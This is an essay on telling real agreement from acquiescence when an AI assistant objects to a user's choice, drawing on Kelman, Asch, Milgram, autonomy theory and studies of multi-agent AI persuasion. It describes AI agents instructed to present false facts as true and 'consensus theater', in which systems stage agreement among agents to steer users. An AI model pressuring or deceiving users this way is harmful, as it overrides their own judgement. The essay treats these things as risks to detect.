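# Acquiescence to AI assistants from fatigue, deference and conversational pressure

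## The task of telling agreement from giving in

Acquiescence is saying yes, or doing as one is told, without conviction. People acquiesce to doctors, salespeople and relatives, and they can also acquiesce to an AI assistant. When an assistant objects to what a user wants to do, the user may agree because she has changed her mind, because she trusts the assistant, out of politeness, or because she wants to end the conversation. Social psychologists have studied the difference between a changed mind and a compliant answer since the 1950s, and philosophers have written about what makes a choice a person's own. Both bodies of work are useful to people who design assistants, test them or judge their transcripts.

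In an invented case, a woman of 58 has spent an hour on her household budget with an AI assistant. She tells it that she wants to withdraw her pension savings and buy into her brother's bakery. The assistant objects that her whole retirement would then depend on one small business, and she answers that she knows the bakery well. It objects that a large withdrawal may bring a tax bill, and she says she has allowed for one. It then objects that if she lost the money, she could lose her brother too, and she writes, "Fine, you're probably right."

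A challenge is a turn in which the assistant objects to the user's stated choice, so the assistant has made three. Agreement that comes only after the second or a later challenge, as hers did, is a late concession. Whether it is also a capitulation, meaning acquiescence by someone who had first disagreed, depends on whether she was persuaded or only gave in.

The last objection may have persuaded her, because she had thought about the money but never about family Christmases after it was gone. If so, she has reached private acceptance, which means she holds the view she agreed to even when nobody is asking.

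She may instead trust the assistant's judgement. She has no settled view on what a loss would do to the family, but she supposes that the assistant knows more than she does about people who cash in their pensions. This is deference, which means adopting a judgement because of who gives it rather than the reasons given. Deference can be reasonable, as it usually is towards a pharmacist, and she may sincerely believe the judgement she adopts.

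She could also say "you're probably right" out of politeness. The assistant has been patient and seems to mean well, and people say this to someone well-meaning before doing what they had planned anyway. In that case, she will still ring the pension provider in the morning.

A user may also agree because she wants the conversation to end. She came for help with a budget and has met three objections in a row, and agreeing is the quickest way to prevent a fourth. She could close the window, but she would lose the thread of an hour's work. The exit cost is what a person loses by ending the conversation without agreeing. Hers is small, though perhaps larger than the effort of typing a short agreement she does not mean.

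### Compliance and private acceptance

Leon Festinger distinguished public compliance from private acceptance in a 1953 chapter. People who only comply change what they say in front of others but keep their belief, while people who accept change the belief as well. Kelman (1961), in *Processes of Opinion Change*, cites this distinction and describes private acceptance as more general, more durable and more consistent with the person's other values. Drawing on work by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard among others, he also distinguishes two motives for going along. Under informational influence, people take others' answers as evidence of the truth, as when someone agrees with an AI because they trust it. Under normative influence, people want to be accepted or to avoid friction, as when someone agrees with an AI out of politeness. Researchers have begun to apply Festinger's distinction to AI.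 In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people discussed questions with three AI agents and then rated separately how far they had complied and how far they had reconsidered.

Kelman found that two categories were not enough. Accounts of prisoners whom the Chinese authorities had put through "thought reform" described people who believed what they now professed, so they were not merely conforming. But their new beliefs were isolated from their other values and depended on outside support. Kelman therefore proposed three processes of influence.

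| Process | Why the person accepts | What gives the source its power | When the new view shows itself | In the pension case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | To win a good reaction or avoid a bad one | Control over something the person wants | When the source can observe it | She agrees in the chat and rings the provider next day |
| Identification | To keep up a relationship that forms part of her self-image | The appeal of continuing that relationship | When the relationship is in play | She drops the plan for as long as she sees herself as the assistant's client |
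| Internalisation | The content fits her own values | Credibility | When those values bear on the matter | She tells her brother no and gives reasons of her own |

Limiting a person's choices tends to produce compliance, spelling out what a role requires tends to produce identification, and showing her how an option serves or damages what she already cares about tends to produce internalisation. An objection about the brother could show her how the option affects something she cares about. If it came after two other objections, with no sign that the assistant would drop the matter, it could also limit her choices.

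Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, looks back on his experiments on giving in and agreement. For his doctoral research, he gave seventh-grade pupils a message about comic books that contradicted their existing opinions, then asked them to write essays giving their own views. He pressed one group hard to support the message, with instructions and the promise of an attractive reward, and left another group much freer. The pressed group conformed most in their essays, but a separate questionnaire showed that attitudes had changed most in the freer group, even among pupils who had written against the message. Schoolchildren writing about comic books for a reward are in a very different situation from someone making a decision about a pension. But if anything similar holds for an assistant that keeps objecting, the number of users who agreed is a poor measure of how many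 it convinced, and the two numbers could move in opposite directions.

His 1958 experiment tested when each kind of change appears. Black college freshmen heard one of four taped interviews on an aspect of the 1954 Supreme Court decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as having power over rewards, as attractive, as credible, or as none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one while the speaker watched, one with him in mind but not watching, and one with him neither watching nor in mind. Students who heard the powerful speaker showed the change only when he was watching. Those who heard the attractive speaker showed it as long as he was in mind, and those who heard the credible speaker showed it throughout. The most useful check in the pension case is therefore to ask the woman again next week, without the assistant present. If she has gone back to the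 bakery, that reversion counts against her having been convinced.

Three of the four readings of her sentence fit easily into the table. Persuasion is internalisation, while politeness and the wish to be done are both compliance, since she agrees in order to get a reaction, either goodwill or silence. Trust is harder to place. Kelman puts the influence of experts under internalisation, but he means a person who finds the expert's advice relevant to her problem and usually adapts it to her situation. Someone who adopts a verdict whole accepts it privately without having the reasons for it. She would pass the test of being asked next week, but might have nothing to say if her brother asked her why. Kelman warns that the processes seldom occur in pure form, and the most common case is probably a woman who is tired, polite and partly persuaded.

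### Why challenge her at all

Kelman's results might suggest that an assistant helping a woman budget to buy into a bakery should state its objection once and then get on with the budget. The argument for pressing her further starts from doubt about why she wants to buy in. She may have looked at the bakery and liked the idea, or she may want it because her brother does and she has always done what he wanted. She would tell the assistant the same thing in either case. The counter-reason test tries to distinguish the two cases by offering a reason against the person's choice and taking the response as evidence of how autonomous, or self-governed, the choice is.

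One theory behind the test concerns reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and change one's choice accordingly. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza made it the core of a theory of moral responsibility, which *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) summarises and then criticises. On this theory, people have the control that responsibility requires when the process that leads to their action, called the "mechanism", is their own and is moderately responsive to reasons. Moderate responsiveness requires people to be regularly receptive, which means that across a range of possible situations they would recognise sufficient reasons to act otherwise, in a pattern that makes sense. Someone who pays $50 for a concert ticket should be able to see that $5 million would be too much, and if they see that, they should also see that $6 million would be. People need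 only be weakly reactive, which means that in at least one possible situation they would recognise a sufficient reason and act on it.

Responsiveness in this sense depends on how a person would respond in many situations, most of which never occur. A challenge brings about only one of them, so it may reveal little. Alfred Mele's fictional character Fred fears the outdoors so much that he has not left his house in ten years and misses his daughter's wedding, though he would run out if the house were on fire. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, hold that Fred is morally responsible for staying in because his urge is strong but not irresistible, though they would not be inclined to blame him. Whether or not they are right, a person can be responsive in Fred's thin sense and remain unmoved by every objection an assistant is likely to raise. The woman might ignore a point about tax but drop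 the plan at once on learning that the bakery was insolvent.

Todd and Tognazzini describe Tony, who slaps one particular person. Tony recognises everybody else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but cannot recognise this person's. He passes the test in general, even though he cannot recognise the reason against what he actually does. One repair they consider is to require that the person be able to recognise the actual reason against the act. The same problem could arise in the bakery case. The woman may reason well about tax, interest and risk, yet be unable to see anything as a reason against a plan of her brother's. Her sensible answer on tax would then be no evidence about this blind spot. For the test to work, the assistant has to raise the reason that really counts, and it may not know which one that is.

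Fischer and Ravizza were writing about responsibility, and a person could be responsible for a choice that was not fully her own. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* argues that autonomy, too, depends on responsiveness to reasons. Accounts of normative competence similarly ask whether a person can grasp the standards that apply to what she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, who has completely absorbed his father's values and wants to have the desires he has. Wolf denies that JoJo is free or responsible, because his upbringing has damaged his ability to tell right from wrong. Paul Benson asks for something more modest, the ability to be aware of the standards that apply in a given domain, appreciate them, and use them in weighing one's options. It may never have occurred to a woman who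 grew up in a house where a sister's savings were family money that she could keep hers for her own old age. An objection could give her that thought, or show that it has no influence on her.

Andrea Westlund's view comes closest to recommending a conversation. She starts from the philosopher Thomas Hill's character the Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job, and tends not to form interests of her own. The wife is a problem for theories on which a choice is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly endorses it, because she does endorse her choices. Westlund imagines a friend asking the wife why she is moving to Minneapolis. As Jackson (2018) retells the exchange in *Phenomenology of Autonomy in Westlund and Wheelis*, the wife talks only about her husband, saying that the move matters to him, that it is a great opportunity for him, and that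 "I'm sure he's thought it through."

In Westlund's view, the wife lacks a disposition to hold herself answerable for her commitments. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, Westlund (2011) grants that a deeply deferential person may be able to examine objections and construct arguments. But she does not expect this of herself, and she treats a challenge to her way of life as a question for somebody else to answer. An autonomous person must be open to finding that she cannot defend a commitment, but she does not have to win the argument. A woman who has decided to follow her brother's lead can be autonomous in following it if she will answer for that decision.

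Other philosophers dispute how much this settles. The chapter *Answerability* accepts that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility, but argues that it is not enough for autonomy, which also depends on a person's outward circumstances. Benson (2011), in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, agrees with much of Westlund's approach but adds that people must first regard themselves as competent and worthy to answer. Someone who thinks she isn't competent or entitled to argue about finance with a fluent AI assistant will give way, and her agreement will reflect her self-doubt more than her view of the bakery.

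### What the reply leaves open

The counter-reason test yields a reply, but on Fischer and Ravizza's account, and on Benson's and Westlund's, what matters is its source, and the same reply can come from opposite sources.

Suppose a woman drops her brother's plan after an assistant argues against it. She may have recognized a good reason and acted on it, as she should. But the Deferential Wife would yield too. An assistant that treats agreement as a sign of an open mind will therefore give its highest rating to someone who does whatever she was last firmly told, and she is the person the test was meant to identify. Garnett (2023) argues in *Ghost-Written Lives* that deference undermines autonomy because it amounts to one person's rule over another. Garnett is writing about people, and a machine may not be able to rule anyone in this sense. Still, if the woman drops the plan because the assistant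 told her to, she has changed advisers and has no more control over the decision than before.

If she holds firm, she may have weighed the objection and found it too weak, which was the right response to the tax point provided she had allowed for the tax. She may have failed to take it in. She may be gripped by her values, as Westlund puts it, and too confident to imagine that she could be wrong. Or she may think, with some justice, that she doesn't have to explain to a computer program what she does with her savings. Westlund's answerable person responds to legitimate requests for justification under certain conditions, and Benson points out that this assumes norms about which challenges are legitimate. Nobody has settled whether an assistant's third objection meets them, so she could say "that's my business" and still be fully autonomous.

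Suppose that 100 people hear an assistant's third objection. It convinces 10 of them, who say so, and one in five of the other 90 says yes anyway. The assistant gets 28 yeses, 18 of them from people it did not convince. The share of yeses that reflect real agreement depends heavily on that one-in-five rate, which rises with fatigue, courtesy and the difficulty of ending the conversation. If each further round also convinces fewer people, because the best reasons came first, late concessions will be less likely than early ones to reflect real agreement.

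Asking a person again whether she agrees can also weaken the autonomy that the question is meant to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Sarah Buss, who lists fatigue with pain, fear and depression among the afflictions that can undermine self-government. On such a view only a severe affliction counts, and an hour of budgeting is unlikely to cause one, but further questions still add to the person's fatigue. *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority* argues that a person's authority over her own choices depends partly on others recognising it, and that her autonomy suffers when they do not. An assistant withholds that recognition if she says she has decided and it carries on as though she had not.

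Challenges can still be useful. Westlund distinguishes a person who is "answerable but unchallenged" from one who is not answerable at all, and an observer can tell them apart only if someone questions them in some way. She also holds that how people would respond matters to their autonomy even if nobody ever asks. The woman's choice could therefore have been her own before the assistant said anything, and a challenge can at most provide evidence of whether it was.

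### The steps of the task

For someone with the transcript in front of them, or with an assistant to build, the work comes in this order.

1. Identify the pressures present. In the pension case these include three objections in a row, a machine that sounds expert, an hour already spent and a thread she does not want to lose. Each of them makes a yes likelier whether or not she is convinced.
2. Decide whether to challenge again. A further objection has to bring a reason she has not yet answered, and the reason has to be worth the pressure that comes with it.
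3. Read the reply. "Fine, you're probably right" contains no reason. Had she written that she could not face her brother after losing the money, there would be something to go on.
4. Confirm the agreement without pressing on it. "Are you sure?" from the same assistant, a minute later, repeats the conditions under which Kelman's compliant students went on complying. A question that makes it easy to go back to the bakery is a better check, and so is the same question on another day from somebody else.
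5. Test the assistant at scale. One transcript will rarely show whether an assistant persuades people or wears them down. Many conversations with people whose starting views are on record, and a later count of how many reverted, have a better chance.

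## Checking for pressure to conform

People sometimes give an answer they can see is wrong because everyone else in the room has given it. Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes the experiment that is still the usual starting point for studying this. His results depended heavily on details of the set-up, so someone judging a transcript needs to know which of them the conversation shares.

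### The line experiment

Seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and looked at two cards. One card had a single vertical line and the other had three, one of which was the same length. The two wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch, so the task was easy. The students called out which line matched, in seating order. All but one were confederates who had agreed on their answers beforehand. The real subject sat second from last, so he heard nearly everyone else's answer before giving his own. The confederates answered correctly on 6 of the 18 comparisons, which helped make them believable. On the other 12, the critical trials, they all chose the same wrong line.

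In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) describes telling the confederates to speak clearly and firmly, but not to look straight at the subject or act surprised at his answers. They did not argue with him, so all the pressure came from their number and their agreement with one another.

The 123 subjects answered wrongly on 36.8 per cent of the critical trials, compared with less than 1 per cent for 37 students who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's. Twenty-nine subjects never gave a wrong answer on these trials, and six gave one on all 12.

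So 95 per cent of the subjects defied the majority at least once, though textbooks seldom mention this. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Griggs reviewed 20 recent textbooks and found that 16 gave the share of subjects who yielded at least once, about three quarters, but none gave the 95 per cent. Both figures matter equally to someone reading transcripts. Pressure from a unanimous group is a reason to suspect conformity, but most answers given under it were still the subjects' own.

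When Asch interviewed the subjects afterwards, those who had yielded gave different reasons. Some had quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Some went along so as not to spoil the experimenter's results. Others took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide. One man, who said he had not found the situation trying, explained, "After disagreeing for so long, you figure you might as well agree." That is close to "Fine, you're probably right", though the session had lasted about 20 minutes and nobody had argued with him.

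His explanation may not hold for the group as a whole. Each comparison appeared twice, once in each half of the session, and for four of the six comparisons Asch found almost the same number of errors both times. The majority's influence seems to have reached full strength within a few trials and stayed there.

All the subjects who yielded also underestimated how often they had conformed, so a user who later says she was not under pressure may sincerely believe it and still be wrong.

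Asch then varied the size of the majority. Subjects erred on 3.6 per cent of critical trials against a single opponent, 13.6 per cent against two, and 31.8 per cent against three. Adding more opponents made little difference, and the error rate against 15 was 31.2 per cent.

Subjects made only a quarter as many errors when one other person in the room answered truthfully. Even a dissenter who chose a line further off than the majority's reduced errors to 9 per cent. In one version, a partner answered correctly for six trials, during which 18 of 27 subjects were completely independent. When he then joined the majority, errors jumped to about the level of subjects who had never had a partner. They rose less when the partner left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean.

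Rod Bond and Peter Smith's 1996 meta-analysis pooled 133 studies from 17 countries that used a version of the line task. It found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s and tended to be higher in countries with a more collectivist culture. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland for *The Power of Social Influence* (2023), with 210 participants who each faced five confederates. The participants' error rate was 33 per cent, close to the original, and paying them for correct answers lowered it to 25 per cent. When the experiment used political statements, which have no correct answer, the conformity rate was 38 per cent.

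### Separating the two motives

The interviews suggest both kinds of influence. The subject who decides that he is wrong and the others are right shows informational influence, and the one who hides a defect he thinks he has shows normative influence. Deutsch and Gerard, whose work Kelman drew on, tried to separate the two experimentally in 1955.

They reasoned that normative influence needs an audience, so people who conform only to avoid friction should stop when nobody can tell who gave which answer. Some of their subjects sat face to face with confederates, as in the original experiment. Others sat in separate cubicles and answered by pressing a button, while lights on a panel supposedly showed what the other members had chosen. Subjects in the cubicles made somewhat fewer errors, but much of the conformity remained, which suggests that many subjects were taking the others' answers as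 information.

Deutsch and Gerard then increased the normative pressure without changing the evidence. They told some of the anonymous subjects that the groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets, which gave each member a stake in the others' answers. Conforming errors roughly doubled, even though the subjects had an added reason to be accurate.

Two other variations are useful to a designer. Subjects conformed much less when they wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's, even if they knew they would throw the paper away. They conformed more when the experimenters removed the lines before anyone answered, so that they had to rely on memory and could not check for themselves.

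The woman with the pension savings is somewhere between the cubicle and the classroom. No group of peers sees what she types, but the assistant does, and it will reply. She also told it her plan before it raised any objection, which is a weak form of writing down her answer first. But she cannot check how the bakery will do over the next ten years the way one can compare the lengths of lines by eye.

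### Whether a machine can be a majority

Informational influence should carry over to machines easily, since a person only has to believe that a machine is likely to be right. Normative influence is harder to predict, because people may not care what a program thinks of them. Experiments with robots have had mixed results. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, cite a re-creation of the line experiment in which robots produced no significant conformity, and a later experiment with a different design in which people conformed to a group of robots. In a third, children went along with the robots and adults tended to resist.

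How much an AI's answers influence people seems to depend on the kind of question. *Social Influences in the Digital Era* (Paolo Riva, Nicolas Aureli and Federica Silvestrini, 2022) compared answers supposedly from an AI with answers supposedly from another person. The AI's answers influenced participants more when they estimated the number of dots in a picture, and the person's answers influenced them more when they rated how well a concept described an evocative image. This makes sense if people trust machines to be accurate but not to have taste. It also suggests that an assistant's objection about tax will carry more weight than its view of what the woman owes her brother, whatever the merits of either.

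Lee and Lee describe work by Tianqi Song and colleagues (2025), who found that people felt more pressure, and often changed their stance, when several AI agents voiced the same opinion. The effect was strongest with three agents, and the effect of human opponents in the line experiment also levelled off at about three. With more than three agents, people sometimes push back, perhaps because so much agreement looks arranged.

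### Three agents against one person

Lee and Lee's own experiment is the most detailed on this question. Each of the 127 participants, recruited online in the United Kingdom and the United States, discussed two statements in a group chat with three agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One was a factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family". The other was a question of value or preference, such as whether customers must always tip in restaurants. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100, once before the discussion and again after each of its four rounds.

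The system assigned the agents' positions according to the participant's first answer. For 41 people, all three agents opposed them throughout. For 43, one agent opposed them and two took their side. The remaining 43 also started with one opponent and two supporters, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth. This last arrangement resembles the version of the line experiment in which the participant's partner deserts them.

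The table gives the results after the fourth round, in points on the 100-point opinion scale. Distance moved counts a change in either direction, and net movement is the average shift towards the opposing side.

| Arrangement of agents | Distance moved, value question | Distance moved, factual question | Net movement towards the opponents, factual question | Changed sides at least once, factual question |
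|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three oppose | 15.7 | 39.5 | 16.2 | 46% |
| One opposes, two support | 15.4 | 28.5 | 13.7 | 26% |
| Opposition spreads from one to three | 15.5 | 24.2 | 8.4 | 37% |

On factual questions, people facing a unanimous group moved much further than people in the other two arrangements, and the difference was statistically reliable by the later rounds. But they moved in both directions. About a quarter stayed on the agents' side of their starting point throughout, 17 per cent stayed on the other side, more convinced than at the start, and the rest went back and forth. As a result, the net movement towards the agents did not differ reliably between the three arrangements, and neither did the share who changed sides. On average, a single opponent whom two other agents contradicted moved people almost as far towards its position as three opponents in agreement moved them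 towards theirs.

When all the agents opposed them, people also shifted their answers to value questions, by 8 points after the first round and almost 16 after the fourth. They shifted just as far when two of the three agents agreed with them, so unanimity had no visible effect. The study had no control group that answered the same question five times without agents, so part of the shift may be ordinary variation in people's answers when they are asked repeatedly. Franzen and Mader found that a human majority did influence political opinions, so the weak result for values may be because the pressure came from AI agents rather than people.

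The factual result also calls for caution. Agents that had to oppose a true statement were told to present a plausible but false fact as if it were true, so participants who changed their minds may have believed a lie rather than yielded to a group. And since half the statements were false, some of those who changed their minds were being corrected. The experiment shows that three agreeing agents unsettle people's factual beliefs, but it cannot show how much of the effect came from the number of agents and how much from their claims.

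### What participants said about their own answers

After each discussion, participants rated compliance items, which asked whether social pressure had made them answer differently from what they believed, and conversion items, which asked whether their belief had changed. These are close to the two explanations for a late concession that a judge would most want to tell apart.

Compliance ratings were low, averaging 2.2, compared with 4.6 for conversion. Lee and Lee found that the agents' arrangement had no effect on either rating, although unanimity had shifted people's answers the most. Participants reported somewhat more compliance on factual questions than on value questions. Those who were more accepting of AI in general reported more compliance and more conversion. A standard measure of how easily other people influence someone predicted neither.

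The simplest reading of the low compliance ratings is that few people gave in against their beliefs. Lee and Lee lean towards another reading, that participants used the agents' agreement as a shortcut but still thought of their answers as their own. This has some support from the line experiment, where some subjects underestimated how often they had conformed. The ratings fit both readings, because someone who was really persuaded and someone who did not notice the pressure would both report low compliance. The items were also new, so nobody has checked them against behaviour, for instance by asking participants again a week later.

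The written comments are sometimes more revealing. One participant, who had watched the agents change sides, wrote, "I aligned publicly but wasn't fully convinced", which is compliance in Kelman's sense. Another, in the group where all three agents were set to oppose the participant, wrote that the AIs had agreed with the participant's existing view. Perhaps the system had misjudged that person's starting position, or perhaps the person had changed their mind and forgotten the earlier view, in which case no question about pressure would have detected the change.

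People also moved furthest in response to the agents they trusted least. On factual questions, participants rated the unanimous agents 3.5 out of 7 for trust and the agents in the group with one dissenter 4.8. The two agents in that group that took the participant's side raised its average, but the dissenter's own ratings were only slightly lower. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a shorter paper on the same experiment, reports that some participants thought the agents sounded scripted, inferred that they were coordinating, and held their positions. Others dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and gave more weight to the one that disagreed.

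### When another AI gives in first

An agent can also apply pressure from the user's own side. Sasaki and Inaba had 480 people in Japan talk about healthy eating with a persuading agent that ran on GPT-4.1. In three of the four conditions, a second agent called Yuu took the same role as the participant and was sceptical at first. Yuu changed its mind in the third of the five turns in two of these conditions and stayed unconvinced in the other.

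Participants' acceptance jumped in the turn when Yuu gave in. When Yuu held out, acceptance did not jump, and participants' attitudes to eating well changed less than those of people who had talked only to the persuader. Yuu's refusal seems to have had some of the effect of an ally in the line experiment.

The evidence that a persuaded companion adds anything is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Participants whose companion, Yuu, gave in did not change their attitudes significantly more than participants without Yuu. Part of the jump in acceptance was a recovery, because Yuu's early doubts had kept acceptance low in the first two turns. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for, because they practised judging whether an agent had been persuaded before they rated their own acceptance, turn by turn, after the conversation.

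Some participants had five turns of small talk with Yuu before the persuasion began. Among those whose Yuu gave in, participants who had chatted first changed their attitude by 0.4 points more, on a five-point scale, than those who had not. People seem readier to follow a companion they have got to know, so the woman's hour with the assistant might likewise give its opinion more influence on her. But Yuu was a fellow listener and her assistant is the one objecting, so the result may not transfer.

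### Signs of conformity in a transcript

The clearest sign of pressure to conform is that several voices agree. Some products show the user a panel of agents, or have separate "reviewers" check a plan. Suppose the pension assistant had brought in a tax reviewer, a risk reviewer and a family reviewer, each with one objection. The woman would have read the same three arguments but faced a unanimous group of three, about the size at which the effect was strongest with both human opponents and AI agents. Her agreement would then deserve more doubt than if one assistant had made all three arguments.

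Agreement between reviewers may also be weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose a user with no view of her own asks three reviewers a yes-or-no question, and each reviewer is right 70 per cent of the time. If they judge independently and all agree, they are right about 93 per cent of the time. If they are copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, they are right only 70 per cent of the time. A user who sees three names will probably assume they are independent. Lee and Lee suggest showing whether agents share sources and when they are recycling the same evidence, and they use the term "consensus theater" for systems that stage agreement to steer people.

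The judge should next look for uncertain facts. Subjects conformed more when they had to judge the lines from memory, and unanimous agents unsettled people on facts but had no special effect on values. The woman probably cannot check the tax bill on a pension withdrawal in the middle of a conversation, so if her agreement depends on it, the judge should ask whether she had any means of knowing it. How much she minds risking her relationship with her brother is for her to say, and a sudden change on that point needs an explanation other than conformity to a machine.

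It also matters whether other people can see the answers. In a shared planning tool, or a group chat that includes the brother, she would be answering in front of people she has to live with. Researchers testing an assistant should remember that participants may answer for the researcher's benefit, as some subjects in the line experiment did.

With a single assistant, there is no unanimous majority and no audience of peers. In the line experiment, a single opponent caused errors on only 3.6 per cent of critical trials, but that figure is a poor guide to the effect of an AI assistant because the opponent gave no reasons and the subject could see the lines for himself. With the assistant, the facts are still uncertain, her reply still goes to the assistant, and she has no ally in the conversation to say that buying into a family business can be sensible. An assistant could supply some of that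 support by giving the best case for her plan along with its objection.

A single assistant can also create pressure to conform by citing a majority, for example by saying that most financial advisers would warn against the plan. Before Asch's line experiment, psychologists had often found that people changed their stated opinions when told what a large group or an authority thought, even when the consensus was invented. Asch suspected that some of those people were only giving the answers they thought good subjects should give. Either way, a claim about what most advisers think should count as pressure unless the assistant also gives their reasons.

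Nothing of that kind appears in the pension transcript. The woman heard one voice, in a private chat, and its last objection was about her family rather than a fact she could not check, so pressure to conform is unlikely to explain her reply. One voice can still have great influence if the listener takes it for an authority, as Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience showed, and an hour of conversation can tire anyone.

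## Checking for deference to the machine

### Orders and appeals in Milgram's laboratory

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, published the first of his obedience experiments in 1963. Forty men had answered an advertisement for a study of memory. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher" and an accomplice the "learner", who was strapped to a chair in the next room. For every wrong answer, the teacher was told to press the next of 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, but the teacher did not know that. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall. After 315 he stopped answering, and the experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a mistake.

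When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter had four scripted prods, and he moved to the next only when the one before had failed:

1. "Please continue."
2. "The experiment requires that you continue."
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue."
4. "You have no other choice, you must go on."

If the teacher still refused, the session ended. Twenty-six of the 40 men, or 65 per cent, went on to 450 volts.

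Many of the teachers in Milgram's experiment sweated, trembled and protested. They obeyed without accepting the instructions, so they acquiesced but did not defer. Milgram's later variations support the same conclusion. When the experimenter left the room and gave instructions by telephone, only about a fifth of the teachers went to the highest voltage, and some assured him that they were raising the voltage while they pressed the lowest switch. When two experimenters gave contradictory instructions, nobody went to the highest voltage.

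Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's obedience experiment in 2009. In the version he copied, the learner first demands to be let out at 150 volts. Burger stopped every session there because 79 per cent of Milgram's subjects who passed that point had continued to 450 volts, the maximum. Seventy per cent of Burger's participants were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5 per cent of Milgram's, a difference that chance could explain. Burger could only infer from Milgram's data how many of his own participants would have reached 450 volts.

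Psychologists dispute whether any of these people were obeying orders. Only the fourth prod is plainly an order, and when Burger and two colleagues reexamined his sessions, they found that nobody had continued after hearing it. That alone is weak evidence, because only people who had already refused three times heard it. Alexander Haslam, Stephen Reicher and Megan Birney avoided this problem in 2014 by giving each participant only one of the four prods. They used a milder online task, in which people chose negative adjectives for increasingly pleasant groups. The appeal to what the experiment required worked best, and the order worked worst. They interpret this as a sign that Milgram's subjects continued because they believed in the science.

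Dávid Kaposi and Dávid Sumeghy later recoded the archived recordings to see whether the teachers had run the memory test as instructed. Teachers who went to 450 volts had often broken its rules, for example by reading out the next question while the learner was crying out. On this reading, the 65 per cent counted as "obedient" kept pressing the switches but were no longer running the test as the experimenter had described it.

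For someone reading transcripts, this dispute is useful for what it suggests about wording. An assistant seldom gives orders, and a user told "you must not do this" may well resent it. A phrase such as "sound retirement planning requires" is closer to the second prod because it appeals to an enterprise the user respects, and it may get agreement from someone who would refuse a command.

### When deferring is reasonable

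Most people could not manage without deference. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the standard account of when deference is legitimate. According to his normal justification thesis, an adviser or official has authority over a person if following their directives would help her act on the reasons that already apply to her better than weighing those reasons herself would. The directive then replaces her own weighing. For example, two people who take a quarrel to an arbitrator defeat the purpose if each re-argues the case before deciding whether to accept the ruling.

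This kind of authority varies by person and subject. In Raz's example, an expert pharmacologist may have no reason to accept the government's authority on the safety of drugs, even though her neighbours have one. He later added that such authority does not extend to matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly.

Linda Zagzebski applied the account to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). A person may take a belief on another's authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth that way than by working it out herself. Zagzebski also holds that the authority's belief replaces the person's own reasons on the question rather than being added to them.

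The main objection to this replacement is Jennifer Lackey's argument that someone who has set aside her own reasons has no way to notice when an expert says something absurd or vicious. Lackey would have people treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are evidence to weigh with the rest. Defenders of Zagzebski's view, including Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, answer that a layperson drops her own reasons on the question but keeps her reasons for and against trusting the source. This answer works only if she has such reasons, and someone using an assistant for the first time may have very few. Another worry, behind Westlund's example of the Deferential Wife, is that a person who takes every verdict on trust cannot defend her own choices.

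Philosophers have begun to ask whether a machine can be an authority of this kind. Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that AI systems can, although they have no beliefs or intentions to pass on. Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argued in 2024 that an AI system cannot be a real expert because expertise requires understanding. They reserved the title for a person and a system working well together. Reliability may be enough for a user who wants to know the tax on a withdrawal. But a person who understands pension tax probably also understands related rules, whereas a system that only tends to answer correctly may get the next question wrong without warning.

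All of these views leave the adviser's reliability doing much of the work, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose that a user and an assistant disagree on a yes-or-no question and make their mistakes independently. She is right with probability *p* on questions of this kind and the assistant with probability *q*. Given that they disagree, the chance that the assistant is right is

*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)].

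When they disagree, the assistant is more likely than not to be right exactly when its accuracy, *q*, is greater than hers, *p*. If she is right 60 per cent of the time and the assistant 80 per cent, the assistant is right in about 73 per cent of their disagreements. If the assistant is guessing, it is right in 40 per cent of them, and she should keep her own answer.

Both numbers change with the subject, and she can learn *q* only from the assistant's past answers or from someone who has checked them. Justified deference therefore varies with the adviser's track record and with the subject, which gives a practical way to check for it. A person who accepts verdicts at the same rate from a good adviser and a bad one, or accepts them on matters she knows better than the adviser does, is deferring without justification, even if the verdict is true.

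### Whether the label "AI" commands obedience

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested whether people follow a machine simply because it is a machine. The study gave 977 Americans a pointless rule. Participants watched 20 ten-cent coins disappear, one per second, and could press a button at any time to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign on the screen turned into a plus, which happened after 12 seconds, so following it cost $1.20. Breaking it harmed nobody and carried no penalty.

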